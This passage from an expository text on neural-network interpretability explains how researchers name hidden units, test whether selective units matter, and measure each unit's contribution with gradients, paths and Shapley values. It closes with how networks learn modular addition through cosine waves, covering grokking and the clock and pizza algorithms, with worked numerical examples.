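Both edits had the effect expected from the unit's name and outgoing weights. But changing an image affects many units at once, so the edits don't prove that the named unit caused the effect. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as proof of causation.

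They used the same method on a network that compares two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One hidden unit responds when the second sentence contains "nobody". Its outgoing weights are −0.117 for "implies", −0.053 for "neither" and 0.047 for "contradicts", so each increase of 1 in its activation raises the score for "contradicts" by 0.164 relative to "implies". In one example, the first sentence says that three women are preparing a meal. Changing the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network answer "contradicts", when the right answer was "neither".

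In this sentence network, the better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the network was when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). A unit that is easy to name may therefore be computing a crude shortcut. In the scene network, however, the correlation was positive (0.31).

### Reading a car detector from its weights

One can also name a unit by examining the weights into it from earlier layers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Zoom In* for InceptionV1, a network trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet. One unit in its middle layers detects cars. Its input comes mainly from earlier units that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights differ by position, so the unit responds to windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom.

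To see why position matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight from the window detector is +1 at the top of the patch and −1 at the bottom, and the weight from the wheel detector is −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom. Windows above wheels then give 1 + 1 = 2, while wheels above windows give −2, which ReLU turns into 0. If all four weights were +1, the unit would respond equally to both arrangements and would detect car parts in any order.

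Olah and colleagues combine this with several other kinds of evidence, including feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Features appear in the resulting image because they activate the unit, whereas an object in a photograph may only accompany whatever activates it. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of curve-detecting units by hand, following their own description of the units, and largely reproduced the units' behaviour. This should have failed if the description had left out something important.

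The car detector is easy to interpret, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This is a case of superposition, and Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish the two. A unit whose best single label is "dog" may therefore also carry information about cars.

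A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, with no common shape that might explain all three. Polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible pairs of meanings.

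It can be hard to tell whether a unit is polysemantic or has one meaning that nobody has thought of. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) clustered the images that most activated a unit and started a separate visualisation from each cluster's average image. One hidden unit in their network seemed to blend turtles with scuba divers. The images that most activated it also included whales and sharks, so they proposed "something underwater" as a better description. They could not determine whether the unit represented that idea or their clusters had mixed separate things together, and two further methods didn't settle the question. As with the vertical-rails detector, the images look like a jumble until someone notices what they share.

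In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) group images that produce similar activity across a whole layer, instead of naming single units. These groups can reveal concepts that no unit represents on its own.

### Whether selective units matter more

Naming units is most useful if the units with clear names are important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found evidence against this. They measured each unit's class selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activation on the class that excites it most and b is its average over all other classes. They ablated units in three networks to see whether ablating the selective ones did more damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10,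 a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

However, class selectivity measures how well a unit picks out a single class, and an intermediate concept usually applies to several. Four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are vehicles and six are animals. A unit that averages 9 on trucks and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 8/10 = 0.8. A unit that averages 9 on all four vehicle classes and 1 on the animals has b = (3 × 9 + 6 × 1)/9 ≈ 3.7, so its selectivity is only about 0.42, although it detects vehicles well. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features of this kind.

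Their measure of damage also averaged over all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured the damage to each class separately. They trained AlexNet, an older network, on the same 365 scenes. Removing a unit that detects beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A loss of 23 percentage points on one of 365 equally common scenes lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in an average. Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%.

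Selectivity predicted the largest loss on any single class but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, predicted overall damage poorly. The largest of 365 changes tends to look big even for an unimportant unit, but chance wouldn't explain why the losses from removing a bed detector were in classes of places with beds.

Zhou and colleagues showed that a trained network relies on its selective units for particular classes, but not that a network must have such units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that ablating units after training can't show whether they are necessary. They instead added a term to the training objective that discourages class selectivity. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need class selectivity to perform well, and in some cases it made them worse. Finding a bed detector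 in one network is therefore good evidence about that network, but another network might recognise bedrooms without one.

### How selective a detector has to be

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that researchers have used the word "detector" too freely. They recorded AlexNet's activations on 721,536 ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. One hidden unit looked like a Monarch butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed Monarchs. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and 72 others didn't activate the unit at all.

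A lower threshold includes more images of Monarch butterflies but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness, which is NeuroLogic's purity minus 1 and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The unit's informedness was 0.82, yet they report that more than 99% of the images that activated it above this threshold were not of Monarchs.

The two figures are compatible, because the second is mostly due to the rarity of Monarchs. If the unit exceeds its threshold on 91% of Monarchs and 9% of other images, its informedness is 0.91 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.82. Those shares amount to about 1,130 Monarchs and 65,000 other images, so roughly 98% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs. On a test set that was half Monarchs, 91% of the images above the threshold would be Monarchs.

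The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, which is lower than the butterfly unit's. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ, but it suggests that the two groups disagree more about what to call the units than about how they behave. Gale and colleagues accept that whether to call a unit a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest as a reasonable standard that a detector should respond to most members of its class, and that most of its strong responses should be to that class.

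An output unit can be reliable even if no hidden unit meets this standard. In the example, the odds of a Monarch start at about 1 to 580, and a response from the butterfly unit multiplies them by about ten. If three such units responded independently of one another, the odds would rise to about 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%. Real units overlap in what they respond to, so the network would probably need more than three.

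The criticism also applies to names from network dissection. Gale and colleagues examined the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. None passed the older test, which requires at least 75% of the images that activate a unit most to show the same thing, and for one unit the figure was zero. Dissection compares regions within an image, so a unit can score well if it responds to the bus in images that contain one, even if it also responds strongly to images without any.

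Feature visualisation did no better in their tests. Volunteers looked at panels of images, each panel optimised to excite one unit, and said whether the images showed a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 59.3% of output units, but for only 4.3% of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The volunteers had to answer "no" to colours, shapes and textures, so the 4.3% doesn't include units that represent those.

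### How reliable the names are

Researchers judge names by different measures, so it matters which measures can detect a bad name. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 measures. It illustrates the problem with six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the first three.

| Name | Share of active images that fit the name | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
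|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the images that excite the unit can't tell "pet" from "animal", because both names fit all three images. Someone who checks only whether the images that fit a name excite the unit can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) gives the highest score to "pet", which is the right name.

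Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for measures of how well a name fits a unit. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the name too narrow. The other adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five measures passed both tests, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between activation and label. Researchers who show people the images that activate a unit most are estimating the share of active images that fit the name, and this share never fell when the name became too broad.

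When balanced accuracy is used to measure how well a unit picks out a concept, it often fails to penalise names that are too narrow. The airplane unit, which scored 85.6%, may therefore respond to more than airplanes. If airplanes are rare, it could also respond to every other flying object without losing much balanced accuracy.

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. On units whose correct names were known, such as output units, correlation separated right names from wrong ones better than IoU did, probably because IoU uses a threshold and discards the differences among activations on the same side of it. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that dissection and its logical extension describe only a unit's highest activations, although later layers also receive the lower ones. Their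 method divides the activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each.

Beam search can also miss the best name for a unit, because it may discard a concept that scores poorly alone but would have worked well in combination. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The paper presents a method that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

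But even the best formula can use only the concepts on the list. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses models instead of people to mark the image regions, so a user can add a concept such as "vertical rails" and search again. However, the models' annotation errors then affect the names given to the units.

A unit's name may also depend on which photographs are used. A detector of vertical rails might be named "fire escape" from pictures of cities and "cradle" from pictures of homes. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat naming as machine learning in reverse, because it starts from a known function and looks for the concept, instead of looking for a function that computes a known concept. This let them adapt the theory of how well results on a sample carry over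 to new data, and derive guarantees for several measures used to score names. Such guarantees can show that a name's score reflects more than the particular images used, but they can't supply a concept that is missing from the list.

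## Measuring what each hidden channel contributes to an image classifier's answer

A unit's name describes what the unit responds to, but not how much that response affects the answer. Ablation measures this by removing units. Contribution analysis leaves the network intact, calculates how much each unit raised or lowered an output on each input, and then looks for units that act together.

### Multiplying activations by outgoing weights

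Sanger introduced contribution analysis in 1989 with a small network that turned written English into speech sounds. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe the measure as the product of a hidden unit's activation, its outgoing weight, and a sign, which is +1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the correct answer. When both inputs of network A are on, its exclusive-or output should be off. h₁ adds 2 to that output and h₂ adds −2, so by Sanger's measure h₁ contributes −2 and h₂ contributes +2.

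Outgoing weights matter because analyzing activations alone treats all hidden units as equally important. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria trained a network with 300 hidden units to pronounce 2,998 words, then grouped the words by the similarity of their hidden activations. "Pint" ended up near "tint" and "give" near "gibe", although the network pronounced all of them correctly. Weighting the activations by the network's outgoing weights for the long and short "i" separated the words cleanly by pronunciation.

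Contributions also predict the effect of removing a unit. If one unit contributes +5 to an output's total and everything else adds up to −3, the total is 2 and the output is on. Removing the unit leaves −3, so the output switches off. In one task that Bullinaria describes, every input depended on at least one such decisive contribution in the smallest possible network, but no input did in networks with more than 150 hidden units.

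Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks with connections that skip layers. Their training algorithm starts without hidden units and adds them one at a time. Every input and hidden unit connects directly to the output. An analysis of hidden units alone would miss what the inputs contribute directly, so Shultz and Elman included every connection into the output. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of contributions that vary most across inputs.

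In one experiment, networks received two digits and a comparison number, and classified the sum of the digits as less than, equal to or greater than that number. The main component ran from "less" to "greater", with "equal" in the middle, and the second separated "equal" from the other two. The hidden unit contributed mainly to the second component. The output units already add up their inputs, so the hidden unit didn't have to do the addition. When the task was multiplication, hidden units also contributed to the main component, as expected, since no weighted sum of two numbers gives their product.

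The same analysis failed on a harder task, telling apart two interlocking spirals of 97 points each. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other, and Sanger's factor of +1 or −1 made mirror images look alike. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane dropped this factor and stopped rescaling each contribution to the same variance. A contribution is a weight times an activation, so dividing it by its spread cancels the size of the weight, which contributions were meant to include. After both changes, two components together placed all but 22 of the 194 points on the correct spiral.

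### When more layers follow

In a deep network, units in earlier layers have no outgoing weight to the output. The natural replacement is the gradient ∂y/∂h, the rate at which the output y changes when the unit's activation h changes slightly. The resulting measure is activation times gradient:

contribution of unit j = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

If the unit connects directly to the output, the gradient is its outgoing weight. But a gradient only describes small changes around the current activation. If later ReLUs switch on or off as the activation grows from zero to its current value, the gradient at that value is a poor guide to the unit's total effect.

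Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem for inputs with a method called integrated gradients. They choose a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, move from it to the actual input in a straight line, and add up the effects of all the small steps. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units under the name conductance. At each step, one multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the gradient at that point:

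contribution of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property known as completeness. (Relevance-based methods, which researchers also use on language models, divide up an output score by other rules.)

A network with one input x and two hidden layers shows why the integral matters:

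h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 1), g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 2.5)

y = g₁ − g₂

The baseline is x = 0, where y is 0. As x rises to 1, h₁ grows but y stays at 0, because g₁ has not passed its threshold. Between 1 and 1.5, h₁ and h₂ each grow by 0.5. The gradients of y with respect to h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 2, so they contribute 0.5 and 1. Beyond 1.5, g₂ switches on and cancels further growth in g₁, so y stays at 1.5.

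| x | y | Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | Activation times gradient | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

At x = 1.4, activation times gradient gives h₁ credit for its whole activation, although most of that activation only brought g₁ up to its threshold. At x = 2, the output has levelled off, so both gradients are zero and neither unit gets credit for the output of 1.5. Integrated gradients give the right total in both cases.

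A curved path from baseline to input would also give the right total but could divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Dhamdhere and colleagues have no such uniqueness result for hidden units.

They compared the measures on an Inception-family image network. For 100 images, they took the ten filters (convolutional units) with the highest conductance and removed them one at a time. The drop in the winning logit correlated at 0.92 with activation times gradient, 0.79 with integrated gradients and only 0.07 with activation alone. They had expected activation times gradient to do well, because removing one filter is much like measuring a gradient with one large step.

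Integrated gradients did better in a second test, which used each measure to select a few filters and then trained a classifier on those filters to tell five classes apart. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for integrated gradients, 57% for activation times gradient and 47% for activation alone. Which gradient measure works better therefore depends somewhat on the purpose, but activation alone did worst in both tests.

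### Grouping channels into modes

CODEC, short for contribution decomposition, combines integrated gradients with Sanger's search for patterns across inputs. Melander and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In such networks, a channel is a hidden unit together with its whole activation map. The method has three steps:

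1. For each of 50,000 images, use integrated gradients to calculate what every channel contributes, at every position, to the top logit, which is the score of the network's preferred answer.
2. Add up each channel's contributions over all positions, to get one number per channel and image.
3. Train an autoencoder to describe these numbers with modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

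An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted code. Here the code has one loading between 0 and 1 for each mode, which is a fixed list of nonnegative channel weights. Any loading below 0.9 becomes zero, so each mode is either off or almost fully on. With three channels, two modes might be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). If both are fully on, the reconstructed contributions are (2, 2, 3), and each mode supplies half of the second channel's value. Melander and colleagues allowed three times as many modes as channels, and the reconstructions accounted for about 85% of the variance on average. They used only positive contributions in this step, so the modes show which channels raise the winning logit but not which ones lower it.

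Melander and colleagues measured the sparsity of the contributions and activations before the grouping, using the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one channel has a nonzero value. With four channels, values of (3, 1, 0, 0) score about 0.74. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer they examined, and became sparser with depth. Many channels that are active on an image therefore have little effect on the network's preferred answer.

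They also added up the positive and negative contributions within each channel separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions usually also had large negative ones. An edge detector, for example, might raise the "panda" logit along the animal's outline and lower it along a fence. This correlation weakened with depth, and later channels tended to have effects of mostly one sign. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both signs to cancel the strong correlations between neighbouring parts of an image, as cells in the retina do. A simpler reason may also be that a channel active in many places has more opportunities for effects of both signs.

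Finally, they measured how closely each mode's loadings followed each ImageNet class, although the autoencoder had received no class labels. Modes found from contributions followed classes more closely than modes found from activations, especially in the middle layers, and more closely than single channels did.

Part of this advantage may come from the method itself. Each contribution is to the logit of the class the network recognises, such as "panda" for an image it recognises as a panda. In the last hidden layer, the same activation therefore gets a different outgoing weight depending on the network's answer, so the contributions contain information about that answer even without labels.

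Results from a vision transformer also suggest that hidden activity can follow a class closely without having the most selective effect on the answer. In two of the three kinds of layer that Melander and colleagues tested, activation modes followed classes more closely than contribution modes did. But removing channels from the contribution modes impaired classification of the chosen class more selectively than removing channels from the activation modes.

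### Removing and keeping a mode's channels

To test the modes on ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found the mode that best followed each class and ranked its channels by weight. They either ablated the top channels or kept only those. For the class "black widow", they used the two best modes. Ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left the network accurate only on black widows.

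Across all 1,000 classes, ablation guided by contribution modes needed fewer channels to eliminate a class than ablation guided by activation modes. It became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks, which may mean that the network begins to represent objects differently there. The method also worked for dogs in general, a category that is not one of the 1,000 classes. After the researchers combined all the modes that tracked this general category and removed their channels from the later layers, the network could no longer classify dogs but still recognised most other things.

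The ablation results are good evidence that the selected channels matter specifically for their class. The results of keeping channels are harder to interpret. If accuracy on a class means the share of its images labeled correctly, a damaged network that labeled every photograph "black widow" would score 100% on black widows and 0% on every other class. Bau and colleagues' balanced test for ski resorts avoids this problem, because a constant answer would score only 50%.

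### What the measurements depend on

Every contribution is relative to a baseline. In the small network above, moving the baseline from 0 to 1.5 reduces both units' contributions at x = 2 to zero, because the output is the same at 1.5 and 2. The choice of baseline is less obvious for photographs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the baseline determines what counts as the absence of a feature, and that black pixels can be features. With a black baseline, the darkest pixels of a black widow hardly change along the route, so they get almost no credit for the answer. A hidden channel that detects the spider could still get credit through the lighter pixels around it.

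The choice of baseline can have a large effect on integrated gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored how well the method identified the important pixels for ResNet-18. The score was 0.16 with an all-zero baseline, 0.27 with the image's average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image.

The contributions also depend on the chosen output. When the output is the top logit, even channels that raise every logit equally count as contributing. Melander and colleagues also tried the difference between the top two logits, in which the effects of such channels cancel out. The contributions were about as sparse as before, though they may have come from different channels.

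Summing a channel's contributions over all positions hides where it acts. A channel that contributes +10 on a spider's body and −10 on the leaf behind it gets a total of zero, the same as an inactive channel. The researchers also summed over image patches in the vision transformer, where ablation worked less well than in ResNet-50. They suggest that transformers may not organise their computation by position the way convolutional networks do.

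The modes also come without names. To interpret a mode, Melander and colleagues trace its contribution back to pixels and display only the parts of the photograph that raised the score through that mode's channels. Two modes that followed the class "violin" picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other things. Someone still has to look at these images and decide what they have in common, and may choose a wrong or overly narrow name, as in network dissection.

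### Strong effects that cancel

A channel can be active but contribute little for two reasons. Later units may be off and so pass on little of its signal, or it may have strong effects that cancel. If an active channel raises a logit by 6 through one later unit and lowers it by 6 through another, its net contribution is zero. On an image where the second unit is off, its contribution would be 6.

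In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by calculating a contribution for every path from input to output. For each path, they multiply the gradients along it and integrate the product from the baseline to the input. Adding up the contributions of all the paths through a hidden unit gives the same contribution for that unit as integrated gradients.

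They applied this to a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers. One unit in the first layer was very active on images of 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3, even though its 16,384 paths to that logit through the next two layers were strong. The positive and negative paths were about as large as those to the logits for 8 and 9, where the unit had a large net effect. For 3 they nearly cancelled, so the unit's net contribution did not reflect the strength of its paths.

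The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. Liu and colleagues search for the strongest paths, discarding any group whose upper limit on strength is too low. This worked on a laptop for a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths.

### Removing units in combinations

One can also measure contributions without gradients, by removing many combinations of units. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, do this with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation starts with all the units removed and restores them one at a time in some order, recording how much each one changes the result. A unit's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

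In the small network at x = 2, restoring either h₁ or h₂ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and then restoring the other raises it to 1.5. Each unit's Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, whereas integrated gradients gave them 0.5 and 1. The two methods differ partly because the Shapley value includes a case where h₂ is active and h₁ is not, which no value of x can produce. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern that some combinations of inputs may look nothing like the training data. But they also give a simple example where the two methods give different answers, and they call preferring one of those answers somewhat subjective.

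Testing combinations of units has a clear advantage over ablating one unit at a time when units are redundant. If either of two units is enough to produce a score of 1, each has a Shapley value of ½, because whichever unit returns first restores the full score. However, a unit that adds ½ on its own has the same value, so Dixit and colleagues note that detecting redundancy requires analyzing pairs of units. They also acknowledge that their method shows what a unit contributes but not how.

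They used the method on digit classifiers with 200 hidden units. When training included a penalty on large weights, accuracy depended mostly on a few units. Removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%, so the units contributed more evenly. In networks trained without the penalty and barely large enough for the task, the average size of a unit's weights was almost unrelated to its Shapley value.

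The main drawback of the Shapley method is its computing time. Twenty units already have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders, so Dixit and colleagues use a random sample of them. For the language model Mixtral, they measured 256 large blocks of units, called experts, using 1,000 orders, which took just under nine days on one high-end GPU. Melander and colleagues needed 4.1 hours on one GPU to compute integrated gradients for 50,000 images and 16 layers of ResNet-50. These times are not directly comparable because Mixtral is a much larger network, but the computing time also grows differently for the two methods. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every unit in a layer, while the Shapley method has to run the network again for each new combination of removed units.

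## How networks add numbers with units that compute waves and ranges

Contribution analysis shows how much each hidden unit raises or lowers an answer's score, but not what calculation the units perform together. Arithmetic is a good test case for studying that calculation, because the right answer follows from a formula and researchers can run a small network on every possible input. Most of this research uses modular addition, which divides the sum by a fixed number p and keeps only the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12, so 10 + 5 gives 3.

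### A hidden layer that adds with cosines

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) worked out weights that let a network with one hidden layer solve this task. The network has one input unit for each value of the first number, a, one for each value of the second number, b, and one output unit for each possible answer, c. Each hidden unit squares its weighted sum instead of applying ReLU. Only one a-input and one b-input are on at a time, so a hidden unit's incoming weights show how it responds to each number, much as the weights in Hinton's network showed how a unit responded to each person.

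Each hidden unit has a frequency k, a whole number that sets how many times its weights rise and fall as the input runs from 0 to p. With w = 2πk/p, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The weight from a is cos(wa + φ) and the weight from b is cos(wb + ψ). The phases φ and ψ shift the two waves sideways. The unit adds the two values.
2. Squaring this sum gives the square of each cosine plus a cross term, 2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + ψ).
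3. Since 2cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y), the cross term equals cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ). The first part is a wave in a + b.
4. The outgoing weight to answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). By the same identity, its product with the wave in a + b contains ½cos(w(a + b − c)).

This last cosine peaks when c equals a + b. It also peaks when c differs from a + b by a multiple of p, because a shift of p moves the wave through exactly k cycles. The network therefore gets the remainder without dividing.

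The unit also passes on unwanted terms, including waves in 2a, 2b and a − b. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) gives the same solution and points out that only the wanted term does not depend on the unit's phases. If many units share a frequency but have random phases, their unwanted waves peak in different places and nearly cancel, while the wanted wave adds up because it is the same in every unit.

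When p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. The table shows cos(w(a + b − c)) for each frequency, without the common factor of ½.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −½ |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −½ |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −½ |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −½ |
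| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −½ |

The three waves all peak at c = 1 and largely cancel everywhere else. The wrong answers all score exactly −½ because the cosines for frequencies 0 to 6 add up to zero there. Frequency 0 contributes 1, so the other six add up to −1. Frequencies 4 to 6 repeat the values of frequencies 3 to 1, so frequencies 1 to 3 add up to half of that, or −½.

With a single frequency, the right answer would still score highest, but its margin over the closest wrong answer would be only 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, compared with 3.5 for all three frequencies. With p = 113, the margin for one frequency shrinks to about 0.0015, so a network that has to be reliable needs several frequencies.

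Gromov also found that ordinary training arrives at nearly the same solution. The trained weights were approximately waves, and the phase of each unit's outgoing weights was close to the sum of its two incoming phases. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the random-phase solution needed, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better. When a network had more than enough units to cover every frequency, the extra units repeated the same frequencies. The same weights work with ReLU, though the hidden layer has to be wider.

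### Finding the waves in a trained transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a trained network to discover what it was doing. They trained a transformer with one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but only began to answer the others correctly after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

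Activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed, so Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each. The network's codes for the input numbers made substantial use of only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly all the weights from neurons to logits. The corresponding wave in a + b explained more than 90% of the variance in the activations along each direction. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from waves of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The outgoing weights of the 44 neurons for frequency 14 also consisted almost entirely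 of waves of that frequency.

Interventions supported this description. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's error much larger, whereas removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted formulas raised the error by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations made the network perform worse than giving every answer the same probability. These tests alter whole groups of units or directions because a single unit may look unimportant only because others duplicate it.

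The waves also appeared in the network well before they improved its answers on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that the wave-based solution developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on the held-out pairs stayed poor. That performance improved sharply only afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. Someone tracking only accuracy would therefore have dated the learning of these concepts thousands of passes too late.

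### One algorithm or several

Researchers disagree about whether all networks trained on modular addition work the same way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that both represent each number as a point on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplying values that depend on one number by values that depend on the other. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the circle the midpoint is in.

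The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints lie at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the logits show the same weakness:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula is zero for opposite numbers. It arises in a network like Gromov's if the two phases of each hidden unit are equal. The unit's weighted sum is then

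cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

so every unit with that frequency receives a weaker signal when a and b are far apart on the circle. With ReLU and evenly spread phases, this gives exactly the pizza factor. With squaring, the factor is itself squared. Independent phases remove the dependence on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which can only combine the two inputs in fixed proportions. In the constant-attention network, the logit for the right answer depended strongly on a − b. After the researchers reduced the input codes to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's logits and the clock formula about 75%. The ordinary network showed little dependence on a − b, which they took as evidence for the clock. They also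 found that several circles can make up for the weakness of one, because two numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The constant-attention network added 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both versions follow a single, more general plan. In this plan, each wave picks out a set of possible answers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. In the table for p = 7, the k = 1 wave is positive for answers 0, 1 and 2, the k = 2 wave for 1, 4 and 5, and the k = 3 wave for 1, 3 and 6, so only 1 is in all three sets.

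The plan resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. A prime such as 7 has no factors except 1 and itself, so the sets are only approximate. For example, the members of the set 4, 1, 5 are spaced 4 apart modulo 7, and the wave is strongest at the middle member, 1. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of p. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' network, which uses five of 56 possible frequencies.

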